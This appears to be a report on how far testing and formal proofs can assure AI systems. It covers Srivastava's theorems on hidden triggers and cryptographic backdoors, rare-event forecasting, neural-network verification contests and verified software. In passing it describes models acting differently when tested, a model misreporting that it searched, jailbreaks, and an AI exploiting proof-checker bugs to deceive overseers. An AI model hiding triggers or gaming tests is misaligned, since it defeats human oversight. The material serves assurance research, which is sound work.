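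All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone therefore cannot provide high assurance. In their example, a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, which suggests that it fails less than once per million miles. Even if conditions never changed, the rule of three would only support the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the car fails no more than three times per million miles.

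The conditions in which people use an AI system change, partly because powerful AI changes the world. Some users also attack the system. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Some frontier models can also recognise when they are being tested, and a system that can do this may behave well only during tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for understanding why a system works, but engineers achieved the improvement without a formal proof for every bridge.

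Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly tests can mislead when they don't match actual use. The theorem concerns a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on inputs that contain some trigger. The trigger need not be malicious. For a self-driving car tested mostly in good weather, it could be snow. The bank's network might approve everyone who applies through a new phone app because the app formats one field unusually. That format is rare in the old applications the bank uses for testing.

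Let ε be the probability that a test contains the trigger, δ the probability that a real input does, and L the extra loss on inputs with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, the probability that none contained the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case the tester has seen exactly what a safe model would have produced. The extra risk is zero if the model is safe and δL if it is not, so any estimate must be far off for at least one of the two. Srivastava proves that, for one of them, the expected error is at least

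(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the unusual format appears in one test application in a million but in half of the real ones, and every such decision is a complete loss. Then ε is 0.000001, δ is 0.5 and L is 1. After m = 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, so the expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. That is large when the bank is trying to find out whether the extra risk is 0 or 0.5.

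The tester's position is worse than this bound indicates, because the bound can be raised. If no trigger appears, the tester has to give the same estimate for both models, and the two errors add up to at least 0.5. Their average is at least 0.25, so the expected error for one of the models is at least 0.25 × 0.905, or about 0.23.

The bank would need about 3 million random tests to have a 95% chance of finding the trigger, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The rule still holds for applications of the kind tested, and the 100,000 clean tests show that the network goes wrong on at most about 3 in 100,000 of them. But half of the real applications are of another kind.

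Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random across the possible inputs, so earlier answers contain no hint of where to look, and m tests find it with probability at most mε, which is 10% in the example. But a trigger scattered this way is, on average, as rare in use as in tests, which also limits the harm it does.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by querying it. Srivastava uses cryptography to make a trigger that is common in use yet hidden from such a tester. Someone with a secret key can produce inputs with the trigger at will, but a tester without the key cannot find one in any feasible time. The proof requires that the tester cannot compute the function the model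 uses to recognise the trigger, so it may not apply to someone who can read that function out of the weights.

These theorems show what testers cannot rule out, but Srivastava says the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical ones hide such triggers. The main proofs require a model that behaves exactly like a safe one until the trigger appears. Ordinary failures tend to show up in similar conditions too. A car that cannot cope with snow will probably also drive badly in sleet, and a tester who notices this can investigate further. Many practical methods for finding backdoors depend on traces of this kind. Perfectly hidden behaviour is more plausible when somebody had the motive and skill to hide it, or when the system can tell a test from real use.

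### Inspecting for a trigger

A trigger may leave a mark on the network's internal activity even when the tests reveal nothing. Srivastava considers a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from that activity, in this case whether the trigger is present. The probe flags a fraction α₁ of the inputs that contain the trigger and correctly passes a fraction α₀ of those that do not. If it flags a fraction q of a sample from real use, the estimated rate of the trigger in use is

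(q − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1).

Suppose the probe flags 90% of applications with the unusual format and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 47.5% of real applications, the estimated share with the unusual format is (0.475 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 50%. With a sample of 10,000 real applications, this estimate will usually be within about one percentage point of the true share, however rare the format was in the tests.

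This calculation is correct, but it assumes that the bank already knows how accurate the probe is and has samples from real use. Measuring the probe's accuracy normally requires examples known to contain the trigger. With samples from real use, the bank could simply test the network again. Half of the new applications would contain the trigger, so ten of them would almost certainly include at least one. The probe is more useful where failures take time to appear, as with loans that default a year later.

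Srivastava also claims that a probe allows testers to estimate the model's total risk to any chosen accuracy from a stated number of samples. The proof does not establish this, because it estimates the loss on triggered inputs from test samples that contain hardly any triggered inputs. The proof's correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong in general. If the probe is right 90% of the time on inputs both with and without the trigger, and a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, the correction turns a true loss of 1 into about 0.56.

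### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can also learn more from each question by asking it many times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely 9,999 times and harmfully once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

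In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that no test has yet produced. They measure how likely the model is to give an unwanted answer to each of several hundred questions, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

The extrapolation relies on a pattern from the statistics of extreme values. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by roughly the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² among 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. A developer would then expect bad answers after release, even though the worst of the 1,000 test questions gets one only once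 in 10,000 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested whether results from a small set of questions could forecast a model's risk on a much larger set. They used Claude models from 2024 and questions that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts of the highest probability for any question were too low about a third of the time, an error that makes a model seem safer than it is.

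Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also depend on later questions coming from the same source as the test questions, and Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale.

Measuring a small probability by repetition takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely it was in the original. If 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each of those was 1,000 times less likely in the original model, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 100/500 × 1/1,000, or 2 in 10,000. Finding no harmful answers in 500 samples from the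 original model would show only that the rate is probably below 6 in 1,000.

In experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. It requires access to the weights, but nobody has to interpret them. It also depends on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the approach to much rarer events by adjusting the model's weights. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, using events whose true probability they could establish separately. For the rarest events in the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. They also tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches by repeatedly making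 local changes to generated text. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which leaves the model unchanged and directs more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure.

Testers can therefore estimate some one-in-a-billion probabilities without running billions of trials. But each estimate applies only to one precisely defined event and one fixed input, and a small change in wording can greatly change the probability. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender roughly 5 times in a trillion. For a reworded version of the question, they estimated 1.5 times in 1,000.

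Developers therefore also need to know what people will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. This brings ε closer to δ in Srivastava's theorem. If half of real conversations contain a trigger, about half of the tests will too.

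Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates they measured after release. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one.

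For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

This method gives an overseer a prediction that the developer makes before release and anyone with the usage data can check afterwards. Outside auditors usually lack that data. When the researchers instead used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The predictions may still be accurate enough to show an outsider which problems are common.

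Testing is still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe which happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. Developers could raise that chance by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but that may not help if the failure depends on a new tool that users of the earlier model never had.

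## Proofs obtained for neural networks

Unlike a test, a proof about a trained network covers every input in a stated region. It usually shows that the network's output satisfies a stated inequality there. The proof applies to the trained weights, so it requires no assumptions about how the network was trained.

### A proof about two units

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the method. Write ReLU(z) for max(0, z), and let

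y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1.

Suppose x is an applicant's rescaled income and y is the credit limit the network suggests, as a share of the highest limit the bank offers. The bank wants a proof that y never exceeds 0.6.

The method that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the network. Since x lies between 0 and 1, so does ReLU(x). Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest value these intervals allow for y is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1. An upper bound of 1 does not prove that y ≤ 0.6, so the verifier reaches no conclusion.

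The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as if they could vary independently. For y to reach 1, the first unit would need x = 1 and the second would need x to be at most 0.5. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that interval bounds take little compute but widen quickly as networks get deeper.

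Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem, because each unit then follows a straight line:

- If x ≤ 0.5, the second unit is 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0.5, the second unit is x − 0.5, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

So y never exceeds 0.5, and the bank has its proof. Both methods are sound, but only splitting makes the verifier complete for this kind of network. If the bank had asked for a proof that y ≤ 0.4, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

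Splitting can require a lot of computation, because each undecided unit can double the number of cases. A unit is undecided if some inputs in the region put it above zero and others below. The second unit was undecided, but the first needed no split because x is never negative. With 20 undecided units there can be about a million cases, and with 300 there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The proof uses ReLUs to build logical operations. For instance, 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of three yes-or-no inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Networks can therefore encode hard logic puzzles, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

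Good verifiers avoid splitting where they can. For any slope λ between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least λz. In the example, this gives

y ≤ x − λ(x − 0.5) ≤ 1 − 0.5λ.

With λ = 0 the bound is 1, no better than before. With λ = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the claim without any split. The leading verifiers search for good slopes and split only when the resulting bounds are still too loose.

### Collision-avoidance networks

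The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network had 300 ReLUs, took in the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

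Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier called Reluplex and checked ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved two versions of this property, each for 42 networks. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a wrong answer in an encounter that was not simulated.

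The failed proofs also revealed faults, one in a network and one in the specification. Reluplex found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property was false for 35 networks, which tended to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft was far away. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable and that the property was too strict.

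Proving one property took more than four days in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four others. It still did far better than the worst case of 2³⁰⁰ suggests, because splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to decide the rest.

Nine years later, three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases in a standard collection, within a limit of 116 seconds per case. The 186 cases included those on which Reluplex had run out of time.

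### The 2026 competition

Those results come from an annual contest. In 2026, thirteen verifiers took part, and the main track had 24 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2025, there were eight teams and 16 such sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

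The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Network's task | Weights per network | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
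| Predict wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Plan power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classify images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognise 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognise objects in large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

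The 94% figure depends heavily on the mix of problems. Nearly a third of the cases concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. On a set of 60 cases designed to include very difficult ones, the winner settled only 38.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The network with 138 million weights has more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. These properties require only that the network's answer for a particular photograph stay the same when some or all of the pixels change within set limits. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of flight situations, which is possible partly because those networks have only five inputs.

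Some of the regions are very small. In one problem set, the network must still recognise an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the set's 100 properties. This is some evidence that the network is stable, but a robot's camera moves much further.

The traffic-sign results show that verification can reveal weaknesses that accuracy scores miss. The three networks recognise between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly. Their designers took three photographs for each network and asked whether small changes to the pixels, at five different strengths, could alter the network's answer. The winner found such a change in 36 of the 45 cases and proved robustness in none.

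Developers can train networks so that proofs are more likely to succeed, but this can reduce accuracy. Ordinary networks can tell ten kinds of object apart with well over 90% accuracy. One network in the set of difficult cases was trained on this task to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. It classifies 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 35%. For a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 steps, the figures are 84% and 66%.

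### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof about real numbers may not hold for the arithmetic a computer performs. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same weights.

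Rounding errors usually don't matter when the margin is wide. The two-unit network's output never exceeds 0.5, so rounding errors could not push it past the limit of 0.6. Cases close to the limit are harder. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region. If its output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the answer still earned points but could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on some borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

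Verifiers also compute with floating-point numbers, because exact arithmetic is much slower. Katz and colleagues admitted that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Ordinary bugs are another source of false proofs. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the verifier NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum, and one from the winner. Some problem sets exist mainly to catch such errors. One contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding, so a buggy verifier might wrongly declare the property proved.

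A false proof can go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer. On the small image transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the problem set's designers had already removed most images where an attack could find one. They warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, so its perfect score here is hard to interpret.

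The same issue arises with the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 cases, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. By the rule of three, this suggests an error rate below about one in 1,000 on similar problems, provided the organisers would have caught every error. Confidence in such a verifier therefore comes from testing, even though its purpose is to provide proofs.

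Proof-carrying code would avoid this, because a short, separate checker would examine each proof. The competition does not yet require verifiers to output proofs that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. An overseer who receives a "verified" network should therefore ask whether an independent program has checked the proof.

### How far proofs reach into language models

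Hatfield-Dodds also argues that large models have too many weights to reason about. Memory is one practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about four gigabytes, before the verifier stores its own calculations. They tried dividing the work between two graphics processors. One method halved the memory needed but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Another left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

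The number of possible inputs is an even bigger problem. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every text. Proofs about many texts therefore need a set of inputs whose structure the verifier can exploit, such as all sentences that follow a fixed pattern.

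Proving something about a single prompt is much easier. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt passes an automatic check. Suppose someone asks the bank's chatbot whether a 16-year-old can take out a loan, and only the reply "No" passes. If the model answers "No" with probability 90% and "Yes" with probability 4%, and the remaining 6% belongs to replies the verifier has not yet followed to the end, the chance of passing is between 90% and 96%. The limits move closer together as the verifier extends the unfinished replies. They are valid at every stage, so the user can stop at any time.

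BEAVER differs from the sampling methods in the previous section, which give estimates that may be wrong by chance. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and the paper applies it to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These seem to be the largest language models for which anyone has proved a property of their behaviour. The property is that the reply to one particular prompt passes a particular check with a probability between two stated limits. Even a slightly different prompt needs a new calculation. For long replies, the limits may also stay far apart, because the probability is spread over an enormous number of possible texts.

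Proofs that cover a region of inputs have mostly involved much smaller models. The image-classifying transformers in the 2026 competition are the same general type of network as those behind chatbots, but have only two or three layers and fewer than 100,000 weights. Their designers kept them small because transformers are difficult to verify. Another problem set has networks with 500,000 to 68 million weights, some of them transformers, but these take only five numbers as input.

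### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier needs a specification. As with harmful advice, nobody can write one for images that defines which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why people train networks to recognize them. Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled, but a proof of it does not cover pedestrians who look different from the one in the photograph.

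Researchers adapt this idea to language in the competition's sentence classifiers. One of the two tasks is meant to help prevent medical chatbots from giving harmful advice. The designers take a sentence and produce variants with typing errors, changed words or a different structure. A language model then turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, which defines a point. The designers draw the smallest box that contains all these points and ask whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

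The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. Both results are hard to interpret because a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a dangerous rewording may lie outside the box. The proofs also leave out the model that turns sentences into numbers, which is far larger than the classifier. They apply only to the boxes, so their relevance to harmful advice depends on how well the boxes capture meaning.

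Another approach uses a second network to describe the inputs. In one set of problems, a generator network produces images of road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the network being verified estimates that distance from the image. By checking the two networks together, a verifier can prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance across a range of scenes, without a formula for what a vehicle looks like. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties in this set and refuted 12. However, such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, which leaves out some vehicles found on real roads.

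Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry reply in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that engineers should start by specifying the whole system. For example, a car needs to keep a safe distance from obstacles, and this requirement is easy to express mathematically in terms of positions and speeds. Engineers can then work out what the system needs from the network.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. If the system takes a quarter of a second to react, the car covers another 5 metres first. Engineers can therefore prove that the car stops in time whenever the network reports a stationary obstacle at least 30 metres away. They also learn which of the network's mistakes matter. Missing a pedestrian or a cyclist at 30 metres is dangerous, but confusing one with the other may be harmless if the car brakes for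 both.

This is a good answer to the demand to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but it doesn't prove that the network will report obstacles in time. Engineers still have to measure that by testing, or add a runtime monitor that doesn't depend on the network. The proof about braking also needs an accurate world model of the road and the brakes. The approach is less helpful for a chatbot, because harmful advice has no equivalent of a stopping distance.

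### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN treat a network as a series of arithmetic operations. Some researchers hope that proofs will be shorter if people first understand how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

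One way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 64⁴, or about 17 million runs. If a researcher finds that the model first gives the most weight to the largest number and then copies that number to the output, a proof can check these two steps separately, which takes much less work. The proof then guarantees a minimum accuracy for the model.

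The method also provides a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning an explanation into a program that computes a worst-case limit on performance. A more faithful explanation tends to give a tighter limit with less computation. An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, and a weak limit would be a warning sign to an overseer.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything a network does, and the remainder looks like noise. Suppose a model's output includes 100 small unexplained terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. A proof has to allow for every term being 0.1, which gives a total of 10, even though the total will typically be no more than about 1 if the terms are independent and average zero. In a deep network, these worst-case allowances build up from layer to layer until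 the proven bound is too loose to be useful. The models in the study had only one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with heuristic ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has been developing this idea. A heuristic estimate treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then accounts for it. In the example, the estimate would start at about 1, the typical total, and would rise if someone showed that half of the terms always had the same sign.

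Heuristic estimates might work for networks that are far too large for proofs, but they give up soundness, so for an overseer they are closer to a well-argued forecast than to a proof. An estimate can be badly wrong if an important connection goes undiscovered, as may happen when a model hides a trigger.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved on to real language models but makes more modest claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes an observation about one input and tries to prove that it also holds for all slightly different internal representations of that input. It studies attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a transformer draws on the others. In the second layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, the new method certified 47.9% of one type of claim for changes of up to 0.001, compared with 0.2% for the standard CROWN method. The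 paper also applies the method to the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a larger version. These proofs concern a step inside the model, so they do not show what the model will write.

*BlockCert* (2025) replaces parts of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight chat model, with simplified versions and uses a computer-checked theorem to bound the total error. If no part of the model magnifies the differences it receives, the total error is at most the sum of the parts' errors. The paper cannot prove that TinyLlama has this property, and it measures the errors only on a limited set of prompts. It explicitly offers no formal guarantee for all inputs.

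*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) limits its claims to ones small enough to check completely. The method isolates the part of a transformer that seems to perform one task, restricts the inputs to a finite list and considers only a few possible output tokens. A solver can then check, for instance, whether a particular connection inside that part is necessary for the task. This turns a plausible explanation into a proved one, but only for the inputs on the list.

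### What European aviation guidance asks for

Aircraft makers have reason to want such proofs because they need a regulator's approval before they can use a network in a safety-critical function. Collins Aerospace contributed the competition's networks for estimating how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties to be checked include that small errors in the sensor readings do not change the estimate too much, and that the estimate falls in an expected range under given conditions. Seven verifiers settled all 62 cases, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

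The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that cooperate with them (Level 2). Its framework has four parts: an analysis of how trustworthy the system needs to be, assurance of the AI itself, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. Applicants must also define the operating conditions for which they designed the learned component. These conditions resemble the precondition of a proof, although "daylight with light rain" is much harder to translate into a region of inputs than a range of speeds is.

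In November 2025, EASA began turning the guidance into rules. Its first proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, including by supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that the agency wants AI systems to be "technically reliable and operationally understandable". A proof about a network's weights can support technical reliability, but it does little to help a pilot understand the system's advice in time to act on it.

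EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* explains that the rules are meant to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation, including the duty of human oversight in Article 14. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the existing rules for particular areas of aviation. It has also proposed extending its guidance to symbolic AI, more autonomous Level 3 systems, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

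## The record of specified and verified software

Engineers have proved much more about handwritten programs than about neural networks. They have verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler, and professional hackers have attacked aircraft that run verified code. These projects are the best available evidence of how much work proofs take and how verified systems still fail.

### The seL4 kernel

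A kernel is the core of an operating system. It has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do almost any damage. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel with about 10,000 lines of C code.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team verified the core of an operating system. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a detailed one of how it should do it. They then proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, so the kernel never crashes and always obeys its specification. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces access rules, that it can stop programs from leaking information to each other when configured to do so, and that the machine code matches the C code. The team still had to assume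 that the hardware, the start-up code, the cache management and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5, nine of which went into general tools. In 2009 the proof would have filled about 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the kernel. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar kernel would take about eight person-years in total, because the tools now exist.

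Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already revealed 16 defects in the C code. The proof revealed another 144. Most were typos, misread specifications or places where someone had forgotten to update the code, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The comparison understates a little what testing can find, because the first 16 came from work that had other aims.

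Overseers also need to be able to correct a system, and proofs can make this slower. When the team added a simple new command, writing the code took a day and proving it correct took less than a week of one person's time. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that many existing proofs relied on. Repairing those proofs took about a person-year.

### The CompCert compiler

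A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, so a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the developers of the CompCert compiler proved that if it succeeds in compiling a C program, and the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, then the compiled program behaves as the original code specifies.

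*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the verified compiler took only three person-years, and suggests two reasons why it took much less work than seL4. The first is that a compiler's specification is short, because it only has to say that the translation behaves like the original, while nobody can say briefly what a correct kernel does. The second is that a compiler works in separate stages, and each stage can have its own proof.

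Fisher and colleagues compare the cost and speed of several verified programs:

| Program | Size | Labour | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (kernel) | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years, plus 9 for tools | Passes messages about 10% more slowly than an unverified rival |
| CompCert (compiler) | 42,000 lines in total | 3 person-years | Compiled programs run 12% slower than with a common setting of GCC, a standard compiler |
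| certiKOS (runs several operating systems on one machine) | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year | Less than twofold slowdown on most tests |
| FSCQ (file system) | 24,000 lines in total | Under 5 person-years | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified file system |
| SHA-256/HMAC (cryptography) | 407 lines of code, 14,400 of proof | Not reported | Same as an unverified version |

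The computer scientist John Regehr and his team tested CompCert and other compilers with random programs, and by 2011 they had found 325 bugs in total. In CompCert, six bugs that produced wrong results were in a part that the proof did not cover. One test program, for example, checked whether −1 is at most a value that is always 0 or 1, and the compiled version evaluated the comparison as false. Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's description of the processor. After the developers fixed the first six bugs and extended the proof, testing that used six years of processor time found no further wrong results. Regehr later ran two batches of a million random programs each through newer versions and again found no wrong results. By the rule of three, each batch suggests an error rate below about three in a million for programs of that kind.

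Researchers found another error when they extended the proof to programs built from several separately compiled files. The error made a short program print 2 instead of 0. The earlier theorem was still true because it covered only programs compiled as a whole.

The proof checker is another possible source of error. Coq checks CompCert's proofs, and people have found about one critical bug in it a year. One of these bugs let users prove a false statement. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug and approve a faulty compiler as a result. This is reassuring when honest people write the proofs, but an AI system with a reason to deceive its overseers could search for such bugs, so its proofs would need a more trustworthy checker.

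### Attacks on verified aircraft

From 2012 to 2017 the United States' Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether proofs could protect vehicles against hackers. Fisher and colleagues, who include DARPA staff, describe the results. A team of professional attackers first had six weeks with each unmodified vehicle. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

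Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, that it ignores any message without valid credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. The attackers had the complete source code and another six weeks, but they could not break in remotely.

In the next, harder test, the quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter now ran seL4, which separated the flight software from an unverified camera system. The attackers started with full control of the camera system. They destroyed it while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not affect the flight.

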